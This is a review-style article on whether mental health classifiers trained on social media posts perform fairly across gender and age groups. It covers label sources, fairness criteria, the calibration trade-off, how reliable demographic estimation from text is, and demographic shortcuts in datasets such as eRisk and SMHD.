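# Fairness of mental health inference from social media language across gender and age groups

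## How mental health is inferred from posts, and what fairness between groups means

Mental health inference from social media uses statistical models to predict from people's posts whether they have a condition such as depression, anorexia or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Psychiatrists did some of the earliest work by hand. In November 1999, one group followed the psychiatry forum of a Norwegian website and noted how other users answered people who wrote about sadness or resignation (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024, *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*). Computer scientists began working on the problem at a larger scale in the 2010s. They usually justify this by saying that depression often goes undiagnosed and that a model can process far more posts than any clinic could.

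Mental health classifiers use a person's posts to predict whether they have a condition. A classifier can do well on average and still miss the condition in many more men than women, or raise most of its false alarms about teenagers. To check for such differences, researchers need to know who has the condition, whom the classifier flagged, and each user's gender and age. They rarely know for certain who has the condition, and they usually have to guess gender and age from the same posts.

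### From posts to a prediction

Inference starts with a person's posting history. Twitter, now called X, has short public posts. On Reddit, people write under pseudonyms, at any length, in topic forums called subreddits. Facebook posts mostly go to friends, so researchers tend to obtain them from users who agree to share them. Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*. Of these, 32 used Twitter, 8 Reddit and 7 Facebook. Over 90% relied on English text. About 80% used non-probability sampling, so nobody can say how likely a given kind of person was to be included.

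Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018), in *SMHD*, collected Reddit posts from 2006 to 2017 by 20,406 users who had reported a diagnosis of at least one of nine conditions. The users with a given condition form its diagnostic group. They added a control group of 335,952 users who had posted in the same subreddits, had written roughly as many posts and had never used a mental health term. They deleted every post by a diagnosed user that appeared in a mental health subreddit or contained a mental health term, so that a classifier would have to work from ordinary conversation.

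The next step turns each history into numbers, called features. The simplest features are word counts, usually weighted so that rarer words count for more. Others come from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a set of dictionaries that sorts words into categories such as first-person pronouns, sadness or family. Each LIWC feature is the share of a person's words that fall in one category. Cohan and colleagues found that users with depression wrote "I", "me" and "my" more than controls did, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. They also found more references to women among users with depression (0.13) and PTSD (0.22), and suggested that the sample might lean male, with men writing about female partners. If so, how well this feature separates cases from controls depends partly on the sample's gender mix, and the feature could behave differently for women.

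Newer systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network learns to assign to text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook language, embeddings from the language model BERT predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.312, against 0.283 for LIWC and 0.209 for counts of words and phrases. Age and gender alone reached 0.253. Adding them to the BERT embeddings raised the correlation only to 0.321, perhaps because the posts already contained much of the same information.

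A learning algorithm then weights the features to separate the labelled users as well as possible. The weighted features give each user a score, and a threshold determines which users are flagged. The choice of algorithm and threshold affects the balance between missed users and false flags. In the depression task on SMHD, logistic regression on word counts flagged few people. Of those it flagged, 85% had reported depression, but it found only 29% of the users who had. A convolutional neural network found 56% of them, but only 46% of the people it flagged had reported depression. All the classifiers did poorly on the conditions with the fewest users, such as eating disorders and schizophrenia.

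Researchers often compare such systems in shared tasks, in which organisers give many teams the same data and measures. Since 2017, eRisk has released users' writings in chronological order and asked teams to decide whether and when to raise an alert about depression, anorexia, self-harm or gambling. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) give its history in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*. The shared tasks at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, have moved from identifying Twitter users with depression or PTSD in 2015 to tracing changes in a person's mental state in 2026.

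Large language models can skip the separate feature step. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) prompted the open model Gemma 3 to mark eight depression-related emotions in Reddit posts, without training it on the task. Gemma 3 reached an F1 (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.75, close to the 0.80 of a model trained for the task.

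*Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. A language model condenses a user's history into a description of the person's psychological tendencies and style of expression. The system then retrieves the posts relevant to each item of the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and the model fills in the questionnaire as that user might. The total score places the user in one of four severity bands. Language models have changed how people build these systems more than they have improved the accuracy of this placement. On eRisk's 2021 data, the best version of the system chose the right band for 52% of users, against 51% for an older method that relied on hand-annotated posts. On the 2020 data, the older method did better, with 50% against 40%.

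### Where the labels come from

Training and testing both require a label for each user. A clinical interview would be the best basis, but recruiting patients is slow, costly and sensitive, so most researchers use a substitute.

The most common substitute is a self-reported diagnosis, a post in which the user mentions having received one. For SMHD, a program searched for posts with a diagnosis phrase within 40 characters of a condition's name, and a manual check of 900 matches found about 96% correct. The check covered only what users wrote, so it could not confirm their diagnoses. The method also leaves out people who have no diagnosis or keep theirs private, and someone with depression who never mentions it online can end up as a control.

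Other researchers treat posting in a support forum, or following a mental health account, as a sign of the condition. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, point out that this also includes carers, clinicians and charities. It leaves out people who seek support elsewhere or not at all.

Questionnaires and medical records come closer to a clinical judgement. A questionnaire can reach people who have never seen a doctor, provided they agree to fill it in and share their posts. The samples are often small, however, and eRisk's 2021 severity task had only 80 users. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked patients of one urban emergency department for access to their medical records and Facebook posts. Of 683 patients, 114 had a diagnosis of depression.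 Records leave out people who do not get care and people whose doctor missed the condition. Eichstaedt and colleagues note that missed diagnoses are common in primary care, where a visit may last 15 minutes.

Ernala and colleagues showed how much the substitute matters by training schizophrenia classifiers on different labels and testing them all on clinically diagnosed patients and screened healthy volunteers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

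| Label used for training | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on patients and healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Following a schizophrenia charity's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Self-reported diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data did far worse than chance on patients. The test included only 29 people, and nearly all their text came from Facebook while the substitute labels came from Twitter, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, good results against self-reports are weak evidence that a classifier can predict diagnoses.

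The filters also matter for fairness because they may affect some groups more than others. If men disclose a diagnosis less readily than women, a dataset of self-reports will include few men with the condition, and they may be unusually open about it. A classifier could then perform equally well for the women and men in the dataset but unequally for women and men in general.

### Error rates and fairness criteria on one example

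Suppose a classifier reads the posts of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 200 | 100 |
| – flagged (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| – missed (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Without the condition | 800 | 900 |
| – flagged (false positives) | 80 | 90 |
| – not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 810 |
| **Base rate** | 20% | 10% |
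| **True positive rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **Precision** | 67% | 47% |
| **F1** | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| **AUC** | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, or in practice the share with the label. The true positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags (160 of 200 women and 80 of 100 men). The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags (80 of 800 women and 90 of 900 men).

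Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It is 67% for women (160 of 240) and 47% for men (80 of 170). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is low when either is low. It also depends on the base rate, because precision does.

AUC normally uses the full range of scores, but it can also be computed from a yes or no for each person by counting ties as half. In both groups, there is a 0.72 probability (0.8 × 0.9) that a random case is flagged and a random control is not, and a 0.26 probability that the two tie, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85.

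Two common fairness criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(flag | condition, woman) = P(flag | condition, man)

Equalized odds also requires the false positive rate, the share of people without the condition who are flagged, to be the same in each group. The classifier in the table satisfies both criteria. If it had flagged 180 of the 900 men without the condition instead of 90, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because the false positive rate for men would be twice the rate for women.

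Hardt and colleagues also explain the problems with two simpler approaches. Withholding gender from the classifier does little when other features reveal it, as words in posts often do. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, which would rule out a perfect classifier in this example, since it would flag 200 women and 100 men. They propose adjusting the output after training, for example with a separate threshold for each group, but whoever runs the classifier must then know the group of every user it scores.

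### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often people have the condition. Among people given a score of 60%, for example, about 60% should have it, and this should hold for women and men separately.

Suppose the classifier in the table gives a clinician only two scores, 59% for anyone with a flag and 4% for everyone else. These are the correct averages over both groups, but they are wrong for each group separately. Among people with a flag, 67% of the women and 47% of the men have the condition, so the clinician would have good reason to take a flag on a woman more seriously.

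One can restore calibration by showing 67% and 5% for women, and 47% and 2% for men. But women who have the condition then receive an average score of 54%, while men who have it receive 38%. Men with depression, say, would look less ill on average than women with depression.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is no accident of the numbers. They considered calibration within each group together with two balance conditions: people with the condition should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it. A short piece of algebra shows why the three clash. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members with the condition and *x* the average score of those without. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

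*p·y* + (1 − *p*)*·x* = *p*, and therefore (1 − *p*)*·x* = *p·*(1 − *y*)

If both groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the two base rates must be equal for it to hold. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

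Their theorem is about average scores, but a similar problem arises with yes-or-no flags. To match the women's precision of 67% while still finding 80 of the 100 men with the condition, the classifier could wrongly flag only 40 men. The false positive rate for men would then be 4.4%, compared with 10% for women.

So a gap on one measure does not by itself show that a classifier is badly built, and anyone who calls a classifier fair has to say by which measure. Researchers also partly set the base rates when they choose how many controls to include. People with depression made up 11% of the users in eRisk's 2025 test set and 17% of the sample that Eichstaedt and colleagues analysed.

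### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The fairness measure to prioritize depends on what happens after someone is flagged. Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity with loans and jobs in mind, where people want a positive decision, but a mental health flag can lead to an offer of help or an intrusion.

When a classifier misses someone who has the condition, that person gets no offer of help, and symptoms may go on for months before anyone notices. Ernala and colleagues describe a patient with schizophrenia whom a classifier missed because the patient's timeline was mostly about travel and hobbies. A late alert causes a milder form of the same harm, so eRisk's measure ERDE penalises late alerts as well as false ones. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) uses ERDE as the target for training a depression detector.

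A false alarm attaches a sensitive label to someone who does not have the condition. One healthy volunteer in Ernala and colleagues' test was flagged for schizophrenia after writing phrases such as "mental screenshot of notes". A false alarm might lead to an unwanted message, or to something worse if an employer or insurer sees the label. A paper listed by the Social Science Research Council includes incorrect and opaque predictions, and bad or unaccountable actors, among the risks to individuals. Eichstaedt and colleagues add that running such an algorithm may turn ordinary posts into protected health information, a drawback even for people it classifies correctly.

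They propose using posts only as a first step, among people who consent. The threshold would favour a high true positive rate, and a questionnaire or a clinician would follow. In that setting a false alarm takes up a few minutes, and equal opportunity is a sensible first requirement. If a platform contacts users unasked, or passes flags to third parties, the false positive rate and precision matter at least as much. In the invented example, 53% of the men the platform contacted would not have the condition, compared with 33% of the women.

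### Recorded differences by gender and age

Base rates of the conditions these classifiers target differ between groups. Population surveys typically record depression one and a half to two times as often in women as in men, and PTSD about twice as often. Anorexia is recorded several times as often in women, in both surveys and clinics, and usually begins in adolescence or early adulthood. Self-harm is most common in the teens and early twenties, when girls and young women report it more often than boys and young men. This gender difference narrows later in life.

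The age pattern of depression is less settled. Surveys in the United States and several other rich countries have found the highest rates among young adults, while some global estimates put older adults slightly above the adult average. Estimates of overall prevalence also vary widely with the population and the definition. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.8% of the world population, whereas Eichstaedt and colleagues cite 7% to 26% of the US population each year.

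Some of these differences may come from who gets diagnosed. Men seek help for low mood less often than women, and some show depression through risk-taking or heavy drinking, which common depression questionnaires do not ask about. Doctors and older patients can attribute tiredness, poor sleep or loss of appetite to age or physical illness. Until 2013, the main American diagnostic manual listed missed menstrual periods among its criteria for anorexia, which did not help doctors recognise the illness in men. Nobody knows exactly how much of each recorded gap under-diagnosis explains.

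Missing diagnoses are a serious problem for a fairness test because they distort the error rates as well as the base rate. If only half the men with the condition in the invented table have a diagnosis, then 200 men have it, and 100 of them are wrongly counted among the 900 controls. If the classifier flags 80 of those 100, then 80 of its 90 "false alarms" about men are correct, and its precision for men is 94%, not 47%. If it has instead learned only how diagnosed men write, and flags just 10 of the 100, then it finds 90 of the 200 men with the condition, a true positive rate of 45% rather than the 80% in the table. Both situations produce the same table, and telling them apart requires labels that do not depend on a prior diagnosis, such as a questionnaire or interview given to everyone in the sample.

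Most studies use only two gender categories, so they cannot show how well a classifier works for non-binary people, and they classify any non-binary users in the data as women or men.

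## How age and gender are estimated from text, and how often the estimates are wrong

To compare a mental health classifier's errors between women and men, or between teenagers and adults, researchers must first sort the users into those groups. Twitter does not give researchers its users' gender or age, and Reddit users write under pseudonyms. Some users mention their gender or age in a post or profile. For the rest, researchers use a demographic estimator, a model that estimates gender or age from what a person writes or displays.

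In *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (2024), O'Connor, Golder and colleagues reviewed 74 studies that estimated the gender or age of Twitter users. Reported accuracy ran from 51% to 97% for gender and from 43% to 86% for age. Nobody can rank the methods from these figures, because the studies used different test data, measures and age brackets. The best F1 for age, 0.94, came from a model that only had to tell 13- to 19-year-olds from everyone older.

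### Weighted word lists

The simplest estimator is a lexicon, a list of words with a weight for each. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, published one for age and one for gender. Their main source was the status updates of about 73,000 Facebook users who had reported both and had written at least 1,000 words. To score a new user, one multiplies each word's weight by the share of the user's words that it makes up, and adds the results to a constant:

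score = constant + Σ weight(word) × (uses of the word ÷ all words the user wrote)

The age score is the estimated age in years. With the gender lexicon, a score of zero or more means "woman" and a negative score means "man".

Take an invented age lexicon with a constant of 23 and three words: "homework" (weight −400), "daughter" (+600) and "I" (−30). In 1,000 words, a user writes "homework" 5 times, "daughter" twice and "I" 50 times. The estimate is

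23 − 400 × 0.005 + 600 × 0.002 − 30 × 0.050 = 23 − 2 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 20.7 years

If the user had written "I" 80 times, the estimate would be 19.8 years. Younger people write "I" more than older people, and Cohan and colleagues found that people with depression also write it more than controls. Depression could therefore lower an adult's estimated age.

Sap and colleagues fitted all the weights together by regression, because people who often write "hair" also tend to write "brushing", and fitting the words one at a time would count the same evidence twice. On 1,000 Facebook users held out for testing, the final gender lexicon was right for 91.9%, and the age lexicon was off by 3.4 years on average. These were among the best results at the time. The gender lexicon was also right for 90.0% of Twitter users and 82.0% of bloggers. Weights learned from Facebook alone gave the right gender for only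 77.4% of bloggers and missed their ages by 5.8 years on average, hardly better than the 6.1-year error from assigning every blogger the same age.

The age error also depended on the ages of the people tested. Most of the Facebook users were young, with an average age of about 23. In a sample with roughly equal numbers at every age from 13 to 60, the average error doubled to 7.1 years. Gender estimates were less accurate when there was less text. The gender lexicon was right for 79.6% of users with 20 posts each, 63.5% with five posts, and 55.4% with one post, which is lower than the 61.7% that would result from calling everyone a woman.

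### Classifiers trained on Reddit posts

For Reddit, the usual training data is PANDORA, a collection of comments by more than 10,000 users, most of whom had posted their Myers-Briggs personality type. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020), who describe the collection in *PANDORA Talks*, took gender and age from flairs, the short tags that users attach to their names in a subreddit, and from comments such as "I'm 18 years old". They identified the gender of 3,084 users and the age of 2,324, who were 25.7 years old on average. They warn that the sample may not represent Reddit users in general.

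Aragón, Fernandez-Pichel and Losada (2026), in *Personality Traits and Demographics Analysis in Online Mental Health Discourse*, trained their estimators on PANDORA and later applied them to eRisk users. They used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups, with weighted counts of words and short phrases as features. They trained it on four fifths of the users and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every user had been in a test. It identified gender correctly for 87.5% of users.

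Aragón and colleagues used four age bands (10–19, 20–29, 30–39, and 40 and over) and reported a weighted F1 of 0.618. This score is an average of the bands' F1 scores, weighted by band size, so a very poor result for a small band would barely lower it. They attribute the modest score mainly to the unequal sizes of the bands.

Gjurković and colleagues also trained a gender classifier on about 20,000 other Reddit users and tested it on PANDORA. It labelled 89.3% of users correctly, but mislabelled 14.4% of the women and only 8.1% of the men. The mislabelled women were on average about a year younger than the women labelled correctly. They were also more likely to have reported a "thinking" than a "feeling" personality type.

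### Names, pictures and profiles

Other estimators barely use posts. M3, a widely used neural network for Twitter, reads a user's name, username, biography and profile picture, but not their tweets, as *DADIT* (2024), a study of Italian Twitter users, points out. This helps in an audit because words in the posts cannot affect both the mental health prediction and the gender label. In one study in O'Connor and colleagues' review, M3 matched the hand labels for 95.9% of accounts on gender and 77.6% on age. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019), by M3's developers, reports similar gender results across most languages, but F1 scores for age that range from 0.28 in Bosnian to 0.73 in Slovenian and Welsh. The developers also noticed that M3 had learned to associate certain sports in a picture with men. This lets it label accounts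 that show no face, but it probably mislabels some women who play those sports.

Only about 30% of Twitter users have a profile image with a single detectable face, according to a finding cited by O'Connor and colleagues. The share may be much lower among people with depression. In *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media*, Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues (2020) studied 8,770 Twitter users whom annotators had labelled as depressed or as controls. Software found a face in the profile pictures of 12% of the controls and 4% of the depressed users. When a picture-based classifier in *DADIT* found no face, it assigned the most common categories in the data, "male" and "above 40". Under such a rule, 96% of Yazdavar and colleagues' depressed users would be assigned the same gender and age group.

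Names predict gender well but age poorly. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models given only the names of 263 X users identified the right gender for 94% and the right age band for 35%, with an average age error of about 10 years. Simple name lists do much worse on gender because they leave many users without a label (52%, by one estimate that O'Connor and colleagues cite in their review). Researchers also use such lists to create training labels, and O'Connor and colleagues warn that this mislabels people whose names are unisex or come from cultures the list does not cover. A model trained on those labels can repeat the mistakes. Four of the studies they reviewed assigned gender by name list and reported no accuracy figures.

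An estimation method may score well because its estimates were checked against unreliable labels. Several of the reviewed studies tested Face++, a commercial service that estimates gender and age from faces. Two teams compared it with annotators' judgements and found it right about gender for 94.4% and 88% of users. Another team checked users' details on LinkedIn, electoral rolls and personal websites, and found Face++ right about gender for only 44.8% of users, or 87.7% of those with a usable picture. That team also tested human annotators, who got the age right for 60.8% of users.

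### Language models that extract or guess

A language model can estimate an author's gender and age from a post without training on labelled users. The safest use is to extract what people state about themselves. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, did this for 456,200 posts from a subreddit where people describe a conflict and often introduce themselves with a tag such as "F29". They first tried a simple pattern search, which misread "I'm 24" as "male, 24". They then used the open model Gemma 3, which sometimes inferred details that were not stated, for example by turning "my husband" into the label "male". They therefore kept only the 119,063 posts on which both methods agreed. Without such a check, inferred labels can be recorded in a dataset as if people had stated them. The paper does not report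 how often Gemma made such inferences.

When researchers ask models to guess, the results vary widely between models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The models first matched the answers to these descriptions, a task where random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, they estimated each writer's age without being given any options. For the 17-year-old, Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17.

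| Model | Correct matches | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | 17-year-old's age correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |

The 17-year-old had written the most formal and hesitant of the three answers, and most models estimated an older age because of that style. Lee stresses that three texts, chosen to run against the stereotype, cannot show how often models misjudge people in general. A long posting history would also give models much more evidence. But the study casts doubt on the common shortcut of dropping users about whom a model is unsure. The three weakest models reported an average confidence of 73% to 88%, and only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right than when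 it was wrong, by a small margin. Adding background information, another common shortcut, may not help either. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's share of correct matches fell from 94% to 69%.

Models can also be biased toward one gender. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), GPT-based models estimated women's ages less accurately than men's, and a small Llama model labelled no accounts as female. The sample was too small to show how large such differences usually are.

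### Which users the estimates misplace

Some people do not write the way others expect of their gender or age. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) measured this with an online game in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*. Players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the user's gender and age. Each of the 200 users received about 210 guesses.

For 16% of the users, most players guessed the wrong sex. For 10.5%, an automatic system was wrong too. One of the users whom players misjudged was a 16-year-old boy who typed hearts and "loveyou" and talked mostly to girls, and 77% of the players took him for a girl. Only 46% correctly guessed the sex of a 40-year-old woman who joked about falling over and about the Dutch cabinet. Players disagreed more about older women than about younger ones, and they often thought older users were younger than they were.

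Nguyen and colleagues doubt that any system can do much better from language alone. The limit probably depends on the amount of text, since Sap and colleagues reached 91.9% accuracy with users' full histories. But more text may not help with someone like the boy, whose style is more common among girls.

Yazdavar and colleagues applied Sap and colleagues' lexica to Twitter users who stated their age in their profile. The table shows the percentage of users in each age band whom the age lexicon placed in the correct band.

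| Stated age | Depressed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 12–19 | 23% | 14% |
| 20–23 | 38% | 31% |
| 24–34 | 65% | 62% |
| 35–46 | 33% | 69% |

In both groups, the lexicon put most people aged 24 to 34 in the correct age band and most teenagers in the wrong one. It must have estimated nearly all of those teenagers as too old, because there was no lower band. Regression tends to produce this pattern because the estimate stays close to the average age in the training data when a user's words give little evidence of age. The youngest users are therefore estimated as too old and the oldest as too young.

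The lexicon also recognised a larger share of teenagers in the depressed group than in the control group, and a smaller share of users over 34, as would be expected if depression lowers the estimated age. The result for users over 34 is uncertain because the test included few of them, and half of the depressed users were 17 or younger. The test also covers only users who stated their age, who made up 822 of the 3,981 depressed users and 239 of the 4,789 controls.

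### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Yazdavar and colleagues report 59% accuracy for depressed teenagers, although the lexicon identified only 23% of them as teenagers. The 59% is the average of that 23% and the 95% of other users whom the lexicon correctly left out of the teenage band.

The gender lexicon was right for 82% of users in both the depressed and control groups, but its errors were distributed differently. It recognised about 87% of one gender in both groups. It recognised 76% of the other gender in the control group but only 50% in the depressed group. The paper does not name the genders, but the figures imply that the first is women, since it makes up about 86% of the depressed group. If so, the lexicon labelled half of the depressed men as women, compared with a quarter of the control men. The test included only about 100 to 150 depressed men, so the exact size of the gap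 is uncertain, but it is large enough to show that an estimator can have the same overall accuracy in two groups and make quite different mistakes in each.

When most people in a sample belong to one group, an estimator can have high overall accuracy just by assigning nearly everyone to that group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude predicted authors' race from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the sample was White, so answering "White" every time would have been just as accurate. Claude correctly identified 96% of the White authors and did little better than chance on everyone else.

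The reliability of a gender label also depends on the mix of women and men among the users. The example below applies the error rates of Gjurković and colleagues' classifier, 14.4% for women and 8.1% for men, to three hypothetical groups of 1,000 users.

| Group | Overall accuracy | Share of "women" who are men | Share of "men" who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 women, 500 men | 89% | 9% | 14% |
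| 315 women, 685 men | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| 900 women, 100 men | 86% | 1% | 59% |

The second row has the gender mix that O'Connor and colleagues cite for Twitter in early 2021. They criticise studies that train and test on artificially balanced data, because the results do not describe a random sample of Twitter users. The third row is closer to the mix one might find among people with anorexia. Overall accuracy would have fallen by only three percentage points, but most of the users labelled as men would be women, so an audit of the "men" would mainly measure how well the mental health classifier works for women.

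An audit therefore needs the estimator's error rate for each gender and age band, measured separately in the diagnostic and control groups. For age, it also needs a record of which bands the misclassified users were placed in. Researchers can get these figures by asking a sample of the users directly, for example in a survey, but they rarely do. One study in the review compared a name-based estimator with users' survey answers and found an F1 of 0.87 for women and 0.77 for men. That may be accurate enough to describe a large population, but an audit would have to allow for the difference between women and men.

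### Non-binary and transgender users

Two-gender estimators mislabel non-binary users, but published accuracy figures exclude these errors because researchers usually remove such users before testing. Gjurković et al. and Hou et al. both limited their gender analyses to women and men. PANDORA contains a third gender label, "t", which its creators never explained, so Aragón et al. discarded the users who had it.

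For transgender users, the gender label treated as correct depends on the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators recorded what the paper calls biological sex, whereas PANDORA uses what people state about themselves, so a transgender woman could be labeled a man in one dataset and a woman in the other. An estimator may also label her a man because of an old username or photograph, or because she writes about subjects that are more common among men in the training data. The audit then counts any mistake about her mental health among the errors for men. Results for "women" and "men" also don't show whether the mental health classifier works badly for transgender people in general.

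*Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of people with a self-reported bipolar diagnosis, used inferred gender only to estimate the gender make-up of the group, because addressing individuals by the wrong gender could hurt them. An audit can also limit its use of inferred gender in this way, since it reports only group figures. A system that sets a separate threshold for each gender, as Hardt and colleagues propose, has to apply a gender label to each user, and a wrong label could change whether it flags that user.

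## Estimated age and gender in different diagnostic groups

Researchers can also use a model to estimate the age and gender of everyone in a mental health dataset. The diagnostic groups usually differ from the control groups in estimated age, gender or both, and a classifier can use these differences as a shortcut. If most users with anorexia in a dataset are young women and most controls are men, a classifier can score well by recognising how young women write. It would then miss men with anorexia and wrongly flag women who do not have it.

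### Twitter users with depression or PTSD

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses*, studied Twitter users who had tweeted about a diagnosis, 483 with depression only and 370 with PTSD only, along with 1,104 random users as controls. The users had written about 3,400 tweets each on average. After removing the tweets that disclosed a diagnosis, the researchers used models trained on about 70,000 Facebook users to estimate each user's age, gender and scores on five personality traits from the remaining tweets.

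They then tested how well each set of features separated each pair of groups. The table shows the AUC. A topic is a cluster of words that tend to occur together.

| Features | Depression or control | PTSD or control | Depression or PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated age | 0.557 | 0.742 | 0.801 |
| Estimated gender | 0.559 | 0.513 | 0.522 |
| Estimated age and gender | 0.590 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| Five personality scores | 0.784 | 0.813 | 0.777 |
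| Age, gender and personality | 0.783 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 2,000 topics | 0.851 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| 12,677 words and short phrases | 0.859 | 0.917 | 0.812 |

Estimated age alone separated depression from PTSD almost as well as 2,000 topics did. The users with PTSD seemed older than both other groups. After the researchers adjusted for age and gender, only a few words and topics distinguished the two conditions. Age can also create false psychological findings. Users with PTSD at first looked more conscientious than the others, but much of this difference disappeared after the adjustment, because people tend to become more conscientious with age.

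Age was far less useful for telling users with depression from controls. It scored 0.557, compared with 0.851 for the topics, so the topics must reflect something about the depressed users besides their age.

Gender separated users with PTSD from controls surprisingly poorly, with an AUC of 0.513. In the US surveys that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite, 5.2% of women and 1.8% of men have PTSD in a given year, which would make about 74% of people with PTSD women. The AUC of a feature with two values is 0.5 plus half the difference between the groups' shares, so gender should have given an AUC of about 0.62 if half of the controls were women. Perhaps men with PTSD are more willing than women to tweet about it, or perhaps the estimator mislabelled many users, but nobody can tell which without known gender labels.

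The ages are also estimates. Users with PTSD wrote more about pain, pills and "meds", which an age model might associate with older writers, so some of the age gap could come from the illness. But part of the gap is probably real, since PTSD in the United States is most common between the ages of 49 and 59, at 9.2%.

### Age as a shortcut for the diagnosis

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues warn that a classifier built on such data would probably over-predict PTSD in older users. This could happen without harming the overall score. Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 100 users with depression, 20 of them over 30, and 100 users with PTSD, 70 of them over 30. A model that labels everyone over 30 "PTSD" and everyone else "depression" would correctly label 70% of the users with PTSD and mislabel 20% of those with depression, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

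But the model mislabels all 20 older users with depression and all 30 younger users with PTSD. Within each age group, it assigns everyone the same label, so its AUC is only 0.5. A real classifier would also use other evidence and make less extreme errors. Its overall AUC would not show how much it relied on age, but a subgroup audit by age would.

A model that has learned the shortcut "older means PTSD" could work especially badly for people over 60. Its estimate may keep rising with age, but in the surveys the share of people with PTSD falls sharply to 2.5% after 60.

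### Reddit users in the eRisk collections

Aragón and colleagues applied their PANDORA-trained gender and age estimators to eRisk's Reddit collections from 2017 to 2023. Users in the diagnostic groups had written that a professional had diagnosed them. Statements such as "I think I have depression" did not count. The control groups contained random Reddit users and people who discussed a condition without having it, including clinicians who gave advice in support forums.

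| Condition | Users with the condition | Controls | Estimated women, with condition | Estimated women, controls | Main estimated ages, with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 134 | 1,153 | 76% | 9% | 76% aged 20–29 |
| Depression | 312 | 2,795 | 58% | 13% | 69% aged 20–29 |
| Self-harm | 297 | 1,914 | 68% | 14% | 41% aged 10–19, 54% aged 20–29 |
| Gambling | 348 | 6,253 | 9% | 18% | 80% aged 20–29, 18% aged 40 or over |

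The control groups had more users in the two bands from age 30 upwards.

These gender differences are much larger than on Twitter. For depression, the estimated shares of women, 58% and 13%, correspond to an AUC of about 0.73 from gender alone. In the anorexia collection, flagging every user whom the estimator labels as a woman would find 76% of the users with anorexia, with a false positive rate of 9% and an F1 of 0.60. The same rule would reach an F1 of 0.53 for self-harm and 0.42 for depression. Training on these collections therefore strongly favours classifiers that learn how women write.

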